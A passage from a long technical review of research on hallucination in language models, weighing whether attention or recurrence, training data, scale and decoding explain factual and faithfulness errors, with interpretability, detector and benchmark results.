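| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 94.9 | 92.7 | 68.2 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 84.1 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 67.8 | 85.0 | 0.0 |

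FalconMamba had the best scores on both tests of memory, which is further reason to distrust its 0.7% on PopQA. It did much worse when the answer was in a passage. The decline was steepest on RULER, a collection of artificial tasks such as finding a sentence hidden in a long text. FalconMamba scored zero at 64,000 tokens, perhaps partly because of the length of the texts it trained on, but it was already 27 points behind Olmo 3 at 4,000.

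Given this pattern, weak retrieval is the most plausible explanation for Sadi and colleagues' results. FalconMamba's difficulty with SQuAD can't come from relying on its own knowledge over a false passage, because SQuAD's passages are true. Weak retrieval is also consistent with FalconMamba's very low implied score on NQ-Swap. The evidence doesn't rule out some additional resistance to false text, but showing it would require a test that gives the two architectures equal access to the planted line.

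Olmo Hybrid has no comparable weakness. It was slightly behind Olmo 3 on SQuAD, clearly behind on CoQA, and ahead on DROP and long texts. Recurrence explains only part of the long-text advantage, because the developers also changed how they extended the model to long texts, removing its position signal late in training. When both models used Olmo 3's method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9.

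The type of recurrent layer also matters. The developers trained small models on the same data and measured how well they predicted the text of maths, code and question-answering tests, in bits per byte (lower is better). At about 1 billion parameters, a transformer scored 0.682, a pure Gated DeltaNet model 0.677 and a pure Mamba-2 model 0.718. The gap between the two recurrent models is far larger than the gap between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer. The parameter counts are not identical, so small gaps mean little. Mamba's results clearly can't be assumed to hold for all recurrent models, but most of the evidence on hallucination in recurrent models comes from Mamba and its relatives.

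None of these larger comparisons included a planted falsehood or a request for an altered proverb. They measure whether a model can use a true context, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't determine what the model does when the context is wrong.

### After the first wrong fact

With any token mixer, each new token depends on those already written, so an early error may cause later ones. Sadi and colleagues tested this in a second study, which did not compare token mixers.

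Three instruction-tuned models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) responded to 200 SimpleQA questions. Excluding hedged answers and refusals, 111 answers stated a wrong fact and then built on it. For example, when asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he supposedly demonstrated the lamp.

Sadi and colleagues cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Two controls count against the common explanation that the model already had the correct information and its later errors kept the answer consistent with its first mistake. Inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when the researchers asked the question again from the beginning, the models gave the right answer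 in only 2 of the 111 cases.

The drop may also be smaller than it looks. Sadi and colleagues selected these answers because each had built on its error, so the starting rate was bound to be high. Any fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors than answers chosen this way, whatever fact came before it. They also note that some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that a new beginning happened to make less likely.

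The questions were also very hard. Sadi and colleagues first wrote their own, but these produced at most one usable error, so they switched to SimpleQA. On easier questions, a model might well have learned the right answer and still justify an early mistake. When the questions are about obscure facts, the simplest explanation of the first error is that the model hadn't learned the answer.

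## What studies of internal mechanisms show

FalconMamba answered questions from memory slightly better than the transformer Olmo 3, but it did much worse when the answer was in a passage. Test scores can't explain why a model would be better at one task and worse at the other, so some researchers study the models' internal computations. They either record what the components compute while a model answers, or change one component and see whether the answer changes. Recording can show that a component's activity accompanies hallucination, but researchers have to change the component to show that it contributes. Almost all of this work is on transformers, so it reveals more about what attention does during an error than about whether another token mixer would have avoided it.

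### How a transformer recalls a fact

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the city from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where this happens in GPT-2 XL. They ran the prompt normally and saved the vector at every position and layer. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring a different saved vector each time. If restoring a vector brings "Seattle" back, the answer depends on information in that vector.

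Restoring vectors had a large effect at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the feed-forward networks contributed most. It also had a large effect at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, where attention contributed most. The late effect is unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction there. The earlier one suggests that the model retrieves facts about a subject as soon as it has processed the name.

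In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how language models recall facts. They blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In their account, feed-forward networks first add many of the subject's attributes, such as being a tower and being in Seattle, to the vector at the end of the subject's name. Attention then brings the relation ("is in downtown") to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads at that token extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

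Attention mostly moves facts and feed-forward networks mostly store them, although Geva and colleagues found that the weights of some attention heads also link subjects to attributes. This suggests that one kind of factual error could arise when the feed-forward networks have learned little about a subject, because the heads still extract something from the subject's vector and the model still has to predict a token. The missing fact would cause the error, although attention would be involved in producing it.

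Meng and colleagues tested the storage claim by rewriting facts. They treated a matrix W in one feed-forward network as a table that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value that represents its attributes. They computed the value v* that would produce a new answer and changed the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) uᵀ

The vector u satisfies uᵀk = 1, so W′k = v*, and the method uses the u that least changes the outputs for other keys. After the edit, the model gave the new answer even when the question was reworded.

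A successful edit doesn't prove that the matrix held the original fact, because a new entry can override something stored elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the tracing results hardly predict which layer is best to edit.

### The same experiments on Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) repeated these experiments on Mamba, a model without attention. Restoring vectors again had strong effects at the last token of the subject in the middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Mamba's block has no separate feed-forward network, so they edited projection matrices inside the block, and this also inserted new facts.

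This is good evidence against attention causing models to misremember facts, because a model without attention recalls them in much the same way. It also agrees with the comparisons of Pythia and Mamba, which gave no sign that attention improves free recall. But tracing starts from facts a model gets right, and two models could recall those facts by similar steps yet differ in how often they invent an answer.

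Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, claim a much broader similarity. They ran Mamba 130M and Pythia 70M on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and used sparse autoencoders to re-express each model's internal vectors as a large set of features, ideally with few active at once. They then paired each of 12,288 Mamba features with the Pythia feature that overlapped it most, measuring overlap as the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with one of Pythia's by this measure.

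However, "strongly" means an overlap above 0.35, and the best pair reached only 0.41. At that level, two features each active on 100 tokens would share 58 of them. Nagaraj and colleagues also set the threshold after seeing the scores and, as they acknowledge, had no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance. Features should be active far less often than that, but the 99.98% is very hard to interpret without a baseline. Sharma and colleagues' interventions are much stronger evidence.

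### Heads that copy from the text

Architectures differ more in how they use a supplied text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how transformers copy from such text. Suppose a story introduces "Harriet Vole" and later mentions "Harriet" again. An attention head in an early layer records in the vector for "Vole" that the previous word was "Harriet". When "Harriet" reappears, an induction head in a later layer matches it to that record, attends to "Vole" and makes "Vole" more likely as the next word.

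The match an induction head makes depends only on the earlier text, so it works for names the model has never seen and equally well for false statements. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models and found that much of the models' ability to learn from the prompt depended on them. Their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attention heads that find information in long texts. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text, asked about it, and counted how often each head attended to the token the model was copying into its answer. Fewer than 5% of heads did this consistently. When the researchers disabled these retrieval heads, the models could no longer find the hidden sentence and made up answers. Disabling random other heads did far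 less damage. On questions the models could answer from their weights, losing the retrieval heads also did less damage.

This is direct evidence that particular attention heads prevent faithfulness errors in a trained transformer. It doesn't show that a model trained without attention would make the same errors, since such a model might learn another way to keep the information. Still, the finding is consistent with results from Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid, which could look up phone numbers with only four attention layers. If so few heads retrieve the information, a hybrid may not need many attention layers to be faithful.

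### When the text and memory disagree

Some heads also influence whether a model repeats a false statement in its prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia and GPT-2 models a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. They found some heads that favoured the memorised city and others that favoured the city in the prompt. Scaling the output of a single head could raise the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88%.

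This may explain how Pythia comes to repeat planted falsehoods. It is also causal evidence that strengthening a head that favours the prompt can reduce faithfulness errors but increase factual errors when the prompt is false. Yu and colleagues identified these heads using facts about capitals, so the same heads may not control other kinds of fact.

### Recognising an unfamiliar name

A model could avoid many factual errors if it detected that it knew nothing about a subject and declined to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 models that were active on names the model knew facts about, and others that were active on names it didn't. These features worked across subjects as different as films and cities.

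Strengthening the "unknown" feature made a chat model decline questions about people it had learned about, while strengthening the "known" feature made it produce false facts about people who didn't exist. The "unknown" feature also reduced the attention that later heads, including those that extract attributes, paid to the name. In these models, then, the signal forms before these attention heads read the name.

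Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which appears to decline to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this default, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The researchers could make the model name a sport for Batkin by changing the features involved.

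The same work proposes an explanation for confident false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model apparently couldn't recall a paper of his. A signal that tracks familiarity with a person will sometimes be wrong about whether the model knows a particular fact about them. This explanation rests on a small number of prompts in one model, though the interventions give it some support.

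None of this requires attention in principle, because a recurrent model also computes a vector for each name and could learn similar features. These two studies tested only transformers, so they don't show whether recurrent models actually learn them.

### How much of the source a hallucination uses

A natural explanation of hallucination in translation is that the model stops using the source sentence and continues from its own earlier words. Attention weights can be a misleading test of this, because a head's output also depends on the values. For example, if a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value is 0 and a weight of 0.1 on a token whose value is 10, its output is 1, all of it from the second token.

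In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) found that their transformers often gave high attention weights to the source's end-of-sentence marker, whose value vectors are close to zero. The higher this weight was, the more the layer's output depended on the translation so far. Heavy attention to the marker apparently lets the model ignore the source, for example when it is only completing a word it has started.

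They therefore estimated contributions with a method that takes the values into account, and tracked them through all the layers. To provoke hallucinations, they inserted a placeholder for an unknown word into the translation so far and let the model continue. The source's contribution dropped when the model hallucinated, as the natural explanation predicts. It was also unusually low when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data. They suggest that the model may treat text in these languages much as it treats a disturbed translation, but say this needs more research.

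Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, got the opposite result. They altered the source instead, by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting an extra token. In one case, a few typing errors in an English sentence about Republicans Abroad having no convention delegates turned the Chinese translation into a statement about who may delete online comments. The researchers collected 2,200 such failures and compared each with the model's translation of the unaltered sentence. The source's contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1 on a scale where the contributions of the source and the translation so far add up to 1.

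The two studies measured contributions differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Where the disturbance occurs probably matters too. A strange token in the model's own output may cause it to rely too heavily on that output, while strange tokens in the source may cause it to rely too heavily on those tokens. If so, the model ignores the source in only some translation hallucinations.

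The hallucinations that Xu and colleagues studied differed from normal translations in how the model used the source. Fewer source tokens contributed, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, and the distribution of contributions stayed nearly the same from one output word to the next. In a normal translation, it moves through the source as the translation progresses. The table gives the difference between hallucinated and normal translations in standard deviations, separately for estimated contributions and raw attention weights.

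| Measure | Looping hallucinations | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens that contribute heavily, by contribution | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| The same, by attention weight | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Similarity of the pattern from step to step, by contribution | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| The same, by attention weight | +1.92 | −1.10 |

Both methods give the same result for hallucinations that repeat a phrase in a loop. For more fluent hallucinations, which matter most because they are more likely to fool a reader, a map of attention weights would have led to false conclusions.

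In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) tried to identify which component fails when a translation model hallucinates. They trained a simple classifier to predict the translated words from the vectors in each layer of a transformer's encoder. On all the sentences from a set of TED talks, its accuracy was 39.0% with the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and 43.4% with the last layer's output. On sentences where the model had hallucinated, its accuracy was 28.6% and 31.5%. Most of the gap between the two sets of sentences was therefore already present in the embeddings, before the encoder applied self-attention.

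The way Yan and colleagues chose their sentences weakens this evidence against blaming self-attention. They counted a translation as hallucinated if it had almost no words in common with the reference, and the classifier then had to predict the words of that same reference. Sentences with free or unusual reference translations would score badly on both measures, even if the model had translated them correctly. By the word-overlap criterion, the model hallucinated on 679 of 2,000 film subtitles, which is a good reason to suspect that many of the cases were just different wordings.

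Yan and colleagues also conclude that cross-attention, which connects the decoder to the encoder, is the most vulnerable part. When they removed it from the decoder's fifth layer, the accuracy gap between all sentences and hallucinated ones shrank from 11.3 points to 1.8, but accuracy on all sentences fell from 59.0% to 23.3%. The gap may have shrunk only because the layer now did badly on everything. They found that cross-attention also made up for some of the encoder's errors, so even in their interpretation it helps in some cases and fails in others.

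None of these translation studies tested whether changing the source's contribution made hallucinations rarer. The contributions are symptoms, but they can still be useful for detection. Xu and colleagues built a detector with fewer than 400 parameters, trained it on hallucinations they had provoked, and tested it on natural ones that bilingual annotators had identified in translations of TED talks and European Union law. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random acceptable output, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored 0.965 for English–Chinese and 0.914 for German–English. With attention weights in place of contributions, it scored 0.686 and 0.701.

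Between a quarter and a half of the test translations were hallucinations, far more than in ordinary use. Among translations of 10,000 ordinary news sentences, about 45% of the 20 that the detector ranked most suspicious were hallucinations.

### Predicting hallucinations from attention

Most hallucination detectors for large language models use attention weights or statistics derived from them. Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024), an early and influential example, compares how much each new token attends to the prompt with how much it attends to the answer so far, on the assumption that an unsupported answer relies less on the prompt.

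Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used a different statistic. An attention sink is a token that receives a great deal of attention despite carrying little meaning, such as the marker at the beginning of a text. The sink score of token i is roughly the average weight it receives from later tokens:

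sᵢ = (1/(T − i)) Σᵤ Aᵤᵢ

Here T is the length of the text, Aᵤᵢ is the weight that token u gives to token i, and the sum runs from u = i to T. The opening marker can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1. If the three tokens after it give it weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, its score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7)/3, or about 1.13. In a long text, the marker's weight on itself makes little difference, so the score is close to the average weight from the later tokens. The detector, SinkProbe, keeps only the few highest scores for each head, and a simple classifier learns to combine them.

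SinkProbe's AUC ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90 across seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It was the best attention-based detector in 23 of the 28 combinations, though usually by only about 1%. The datasets include free recall, reading and mathematics, so the signal isn't limited to faithfulness errors. Binkowski and colleagues also show that some earlier detectors measure nearly the same thing. One uses a quantity that equals the sink score minus a token's attention to itself.

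One study of attention sinks suggests that hallucination accompanies a shift from using the input to relying on what the model learned in training. The study's classifier relied more on sinks with large value vectors, which can affect a head's output. The researchers caution that sink scores are correlational and do not show that sinks cause hallucination. A hard question, for example, could separately cause both concentrated attention and a wrong answer.

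Another result makes a causal reading less likely still. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters a text, a question and an answer the models hadn't written, and trained classifiers on the models' internal signals as they read. Sink scores from the 8-billion-parameter model gave an AUC between 0.80 and 0.88 on three benchmarks. The model's attention can't have caused errors already in the answer, so at least part of what these detectors pick up must be a reaction to an answer that fits its source badly.

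Attention also adds only modestly to other signals. With the same 8-billion-parameter reader, a classifier using vectors from one middle layer had AUCs of 0.862, 0.846 and 0.804 on the three benchmarks. Adding sink scores raised them to 0.874, 0.881 and 0.824. Volodichev and colleagues found that attention features significantly improved F1 in six of 12 combinations of benchmark and reader and never significantly reduced it. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

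The weakness of many such detectors shows when the subject changes. Volodichev and colleagues tuned several of them on one source of questions and tested them on others. The table gives AUCs for detectors tuned on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved texts. (RAUQ needs no tuning.)

| Detector | RAGTruth | CovidQA | PubMedQA | FinanceBench | DROP | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
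| RAUQ | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Sink rate | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| LLM-Check | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TOHA | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Lookback Lens, simplified | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Lookback Lens almost matched the best detector on RAGTruth but did no better than chance on three of the other sources. Averaged over all the sources used for tuning, its score fell by 0.15 to 0.51 when it was tested on other sources. The test used a simplified version that averages up to ten attention heads instead of training on all of them, so the original might transfer better.

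RAUQ and INTRYGUE, which both combine attention with the model's uncertainty, lost at most 0.01, but these small losses make the methods look better than they are. INTRYGUE scored 0.41 on DROP, which means that it ranked supported answers as more suspicious than unsupported ones, whichever source it was tuned on. No method worked on FinanceBench. The samples are small, with 138 to 166 examples per source and typical margins of error of about ±0.09, but we would expect a signal's meaning to change between subjects if it were a correlate rather than a cause.

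Detectors can also learn spurious patterns. On HaluBench, the benchmark these six sources come from, Volodichev and colleagues found that a classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.84 from the answer alone, without the text that should support it. The wording predicted the label, much as it does in SNLI. They filtered the data before running their own tests. A detector trained on unfiltered data could score well while measuring little more than style.

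### Steering attention towards the text

If too little attention to the supplied text causes faithfulness errors, more attention to it should reduce them. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Its system estimates the risk of hallucination as the model writes, using the share of each head's attention that goes to the supplied text. When the risk is high, the system adds a number b to the attention scores of that text's tokens in selected heads. Because attention exponentiates its scores, this multiplies each token's unnormalised weight by eᵇ.

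The change to any one head is usually small. In the standard settings, the values of b for the 16 selected heads in a layer sum to at most 1. If they are all equal, b is 1/16, which multiplies the weights by about 1.06. This would raise a head's attention to the text from 50% to 51.6%, for example. The system makes such changes in the upper half of the layers, so their effects may add up.

Hallucination rates fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points compared with the unmodified models. Because this was an intervention, the drop suggests that attention to the text has some causal effect on faithfulness. It doesn't show that the system chose the right heads, since adding attention in other heads might have had the same effect. The paper's abstract describes the selected heads as ones that underuse the text, but the algorithm favours heads that already attend to it more than others in the same layer.

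Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the hallucinations, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled passages. The implied error rate is about as large as the improvement. The comparison would still be fair if these errors were equally common with and without steering, but the steered models also reused more phrases from the text, and an automatic judge might be less likely to flag familiar wording.

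The reductions are modest compared with the effect of disabling retrieval heads. That isn't surprising, because breaking a mechanism a model depends on is easier than improving one that already works most of the time. Some errors happen after a model has found the right passage, for example when it combines two facts wrongly, and more attention to the text might not fix those. Sahay and colleagues tested only faithfulness to the supplied text, not whether factual errors increase when that text is false.

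### Spurious patterns inside the model

Interventions can also test whether a model relies on a spurious pattern. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a language model's internal vectors to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They traced which features influenced the classifier, judged by inspection which concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier then did much better on biographies where gender no longer predicted profession.

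The features for profession were already available, but the training data did not favor them over those for gender. McCoy and colleagues similarly thought that BERT could probably tell subjects from objects but had learned too little from MNLI to apply the distinction. In both cases, the data had more influence than the token mixer on which information the model used. Marks and colleagues studied only transformers, but the same data would be just as ambiguous for a recurrent model that represented both gender and profession.

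*Overthinking the Truth* found that disabling false induction heads made models follow wrong examples in the prompt less. This is a clearer case of attention causing reliance on a misleading pattern, though the heads were accurately copying a pattern that was in the prompt. The finding is evidence that attention can spread errors from a text. It doesn't show whether attention makes a model more likely to learn a spurious pattern from its training data.

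## What scale and training data change, and what they leave

If a transformer's errors fall sharply when it is made larger or trained on more text, attention can't have made those errors unavoidable. Errors that remain in the largest models might come from the architecture, but they might equally come from the data or from training that rewards guessing. Most studies of size and data compare transformers with one another. All of these models use attention, so its presence can't explain the differences between them.

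### Fact frequency and recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether models recall a fact better when it appears more often in the training data. They searched the pretraining text of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a transformer with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand.

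People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is good causal evidence, although the second model trained on 30% less text overall. The document counts are rougher, since only a third of the matched documents in a manual check contained enough information to answer the question.

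Recall of rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 were also less accurate on rare subjects than on popular ones, and that GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly even when the subjects were popular.

A newer study puts size and frequency into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models and model variants for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic checker compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with bibliographic databases. The researchers multiplied the result by a score for relevance, which gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models from four transformer families, the best fit was

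quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. S stands in for the amount of training text about the topic, which the developers haven't disclosed. The formula predicts these scores for the rarest topic in the study and the commonest:

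| Parameters | 32 works on the topic | 1.2 million works on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in works on a topic has about the same predicted effect as doubling the model's size. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change, the most common topic, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the least common. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far larger than any model they tested.

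The formula explains 60% of the variation among models and topics. Models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, so training has effects that P and S don't capture. The prompt asked for ten references and forbade any commentary, which left no acceptable way for the output to indicate that a model could recall only four. Finding ten works on a topic is also harder when only 32 exist than when a million do, even if a model can recall every work equally well. The low scores on rare topics therefore make the models' recall of any particular work look worse than it is.

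The errors themselves change with size. Llama 3.1's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, produced references of which 72% checked out fully and 13% could not be confirmed. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 30% and 42%. Many of the rest were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year. The weakest models mostly filled in a template. Qwen3 8B listed an author named Smith for every one of the 24 topics. (One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so his colleagues carried out the validation. In 301 human ratings they found no case in which the checker had passed a fabricated reference.)

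Kalai and Vempala's bound on facts seen once estimates errors about facts missing from the training text. Many of the papers in this study were probably in the training text, but the models failed to retain them. Larger models can retain more of their training text, but they can't supply facts that were absent from it.

### How a model learns a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented facts into a transformer's training text and tracked how likely the model was to state those facts. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability rose, then decayed as the model trained on other text. A common fact gets another boost before the last one has faded, while a rare fact may have faded by the time it appears again, if it ever does.

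Storage space seems less of an obstacle than one might expect. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on synthetic biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But the models needed about a thousand exposures to each fact to reach two bits per parameter, and with a hundred exposures they stored about half as much.

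This complicates Smith and colleagues' explanation of their formula. They suggest that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another and rare ones are lost in the noise. Larger models have less interference. Their data fit this explanation but also fit a simpler one, that larger models learn more from each exposure. The study can't distinguish between the two because it used finished models and didn't vary how often a fact occurred.

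Adding facts through fine-tuning can also cause errors. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on questions it could already answer and questions that required new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned the familiar examples but few of the unfamiliar ones.

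One interpretation is that a model trained to state facts it hasn't learned becomes more likely to guess in general. The summarisers trained on XSum may have picked up a similar habit from journalists' sentences containing details that the article didn't support. In both cases, the harm comes from training answers that go beyond the information available to the model, and a recurrent model would have the same problem.

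### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

A model can also give a false answer because a more common association overrides a less common one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with its leader that the word "singer" had too little effect on the answer. The same group named this effect knowledge overshadowing a year earlier, in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

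To measure it, Zhang and colleagues built training sets from pairs of statements that share most of their words but differ in a distinguishing word and in the answer. One version of each pair appears more often than the other. They then computed

R = (how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt) / (how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts and 45% of the rare ones, R is 0.5. Dividing by the rate on common prompts keeps a model that has learned neither statement from appearing free of overshadowing.

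They trained transformers from scratch on these sets, with every statement true by construction. R rose in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities. The first is P, the number of common statements for each rare one, which ranged from 2 to 100:

R(P) = α log(P/P꜀)

where α and P꜀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 5 common statements per rare one to 10 therefore adds as much to R as going from 50 to 100. The second quantity is the length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is one of seven, so the ratio is 7. The third is the size of the model. (The relation can't hold without limit, since no model can give the common answer more than 100% of the time.)

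The result for size seems to contradict the earlier finding that larger models recall more rare facts, but the experiments used different training data. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same small dataset, whereas developers usually train large models on far more text, which gives them more chances to learn a rare association. A larger model could therefore recall more facts in total and still be more prone to overshadowing when one association greatly outnumbers another. No one has shown that this happens at the scale of current chatbots, whose training text is mostly secret.

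The relation does carry over to fine-tuning. After fitting the constants on synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues predicted R for models with up to 13 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on invented facts about places, times and other subjects. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the measured value. For larger models, they offer only single examples. In one, GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box has no chance of being alive, but it answered 50% when a longer description of the apparatus surrounded the word "dead".

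Overshadowing is a factual error that resembles reliance on a spurious pattern. One part of the question predicts the answer well enough in training that the model neglects the rest. A preference for low-sensitivity functions, whose output rarely changes when one word changes, would also produce this error. But the studies of that preference used bit strings and small classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test recurrent models. Their theoretical explanation is a bound on how well next-word prediction generalises, and the bound doesn't depend on attention.

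They also reduced the effect without retraining. Their method removes a word such as "African" from the question "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?" and compares the model's predictions with and without it. Suppose one name has a probability of 0.30 with the word and 0.40 without it, and another has 0.05 with it and 0.005 without it. The method scores each name by the logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.29 for the first and 2.30 for the second, so it chooses the second, which depends on the neglected word.

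With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model improved from 28.8% to 41.9% on altered proverbs in MemoTrap, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on the conflicting passages in NQ-Swap. Huang and colleagues used both tests to compare architectures, and some of the gaps they reported are about this size. If scores can move this much when only the way of choosing words from a fixed transformer's output changes, a gap between two differently trained models is weak evidence about their token mixers.

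### Knowing more and answering wrongly more often

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model answered the remaining questions wrongly or abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model was slightly less accurate but gave about a third as many wrong answers.

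Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, made this distinction the basis of a benchmark, which the testing company Artificial Analysis has continued to run. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined answers, then

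hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate therefore covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. TechRadar, in *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, reported a rate of 91% for that model. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis put the model's accuracy at 54%, which would mean that it answered about 42% of all questions wrongly, not 91%.

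The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with later ones from the company's leaderboard. The later results are those published in April and September 2026 and those for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026. The published pages don't give every figure for every model, so the missing ones are calculated with the formulas above. Because of rounding, these are accurate only to within a point or two.

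| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
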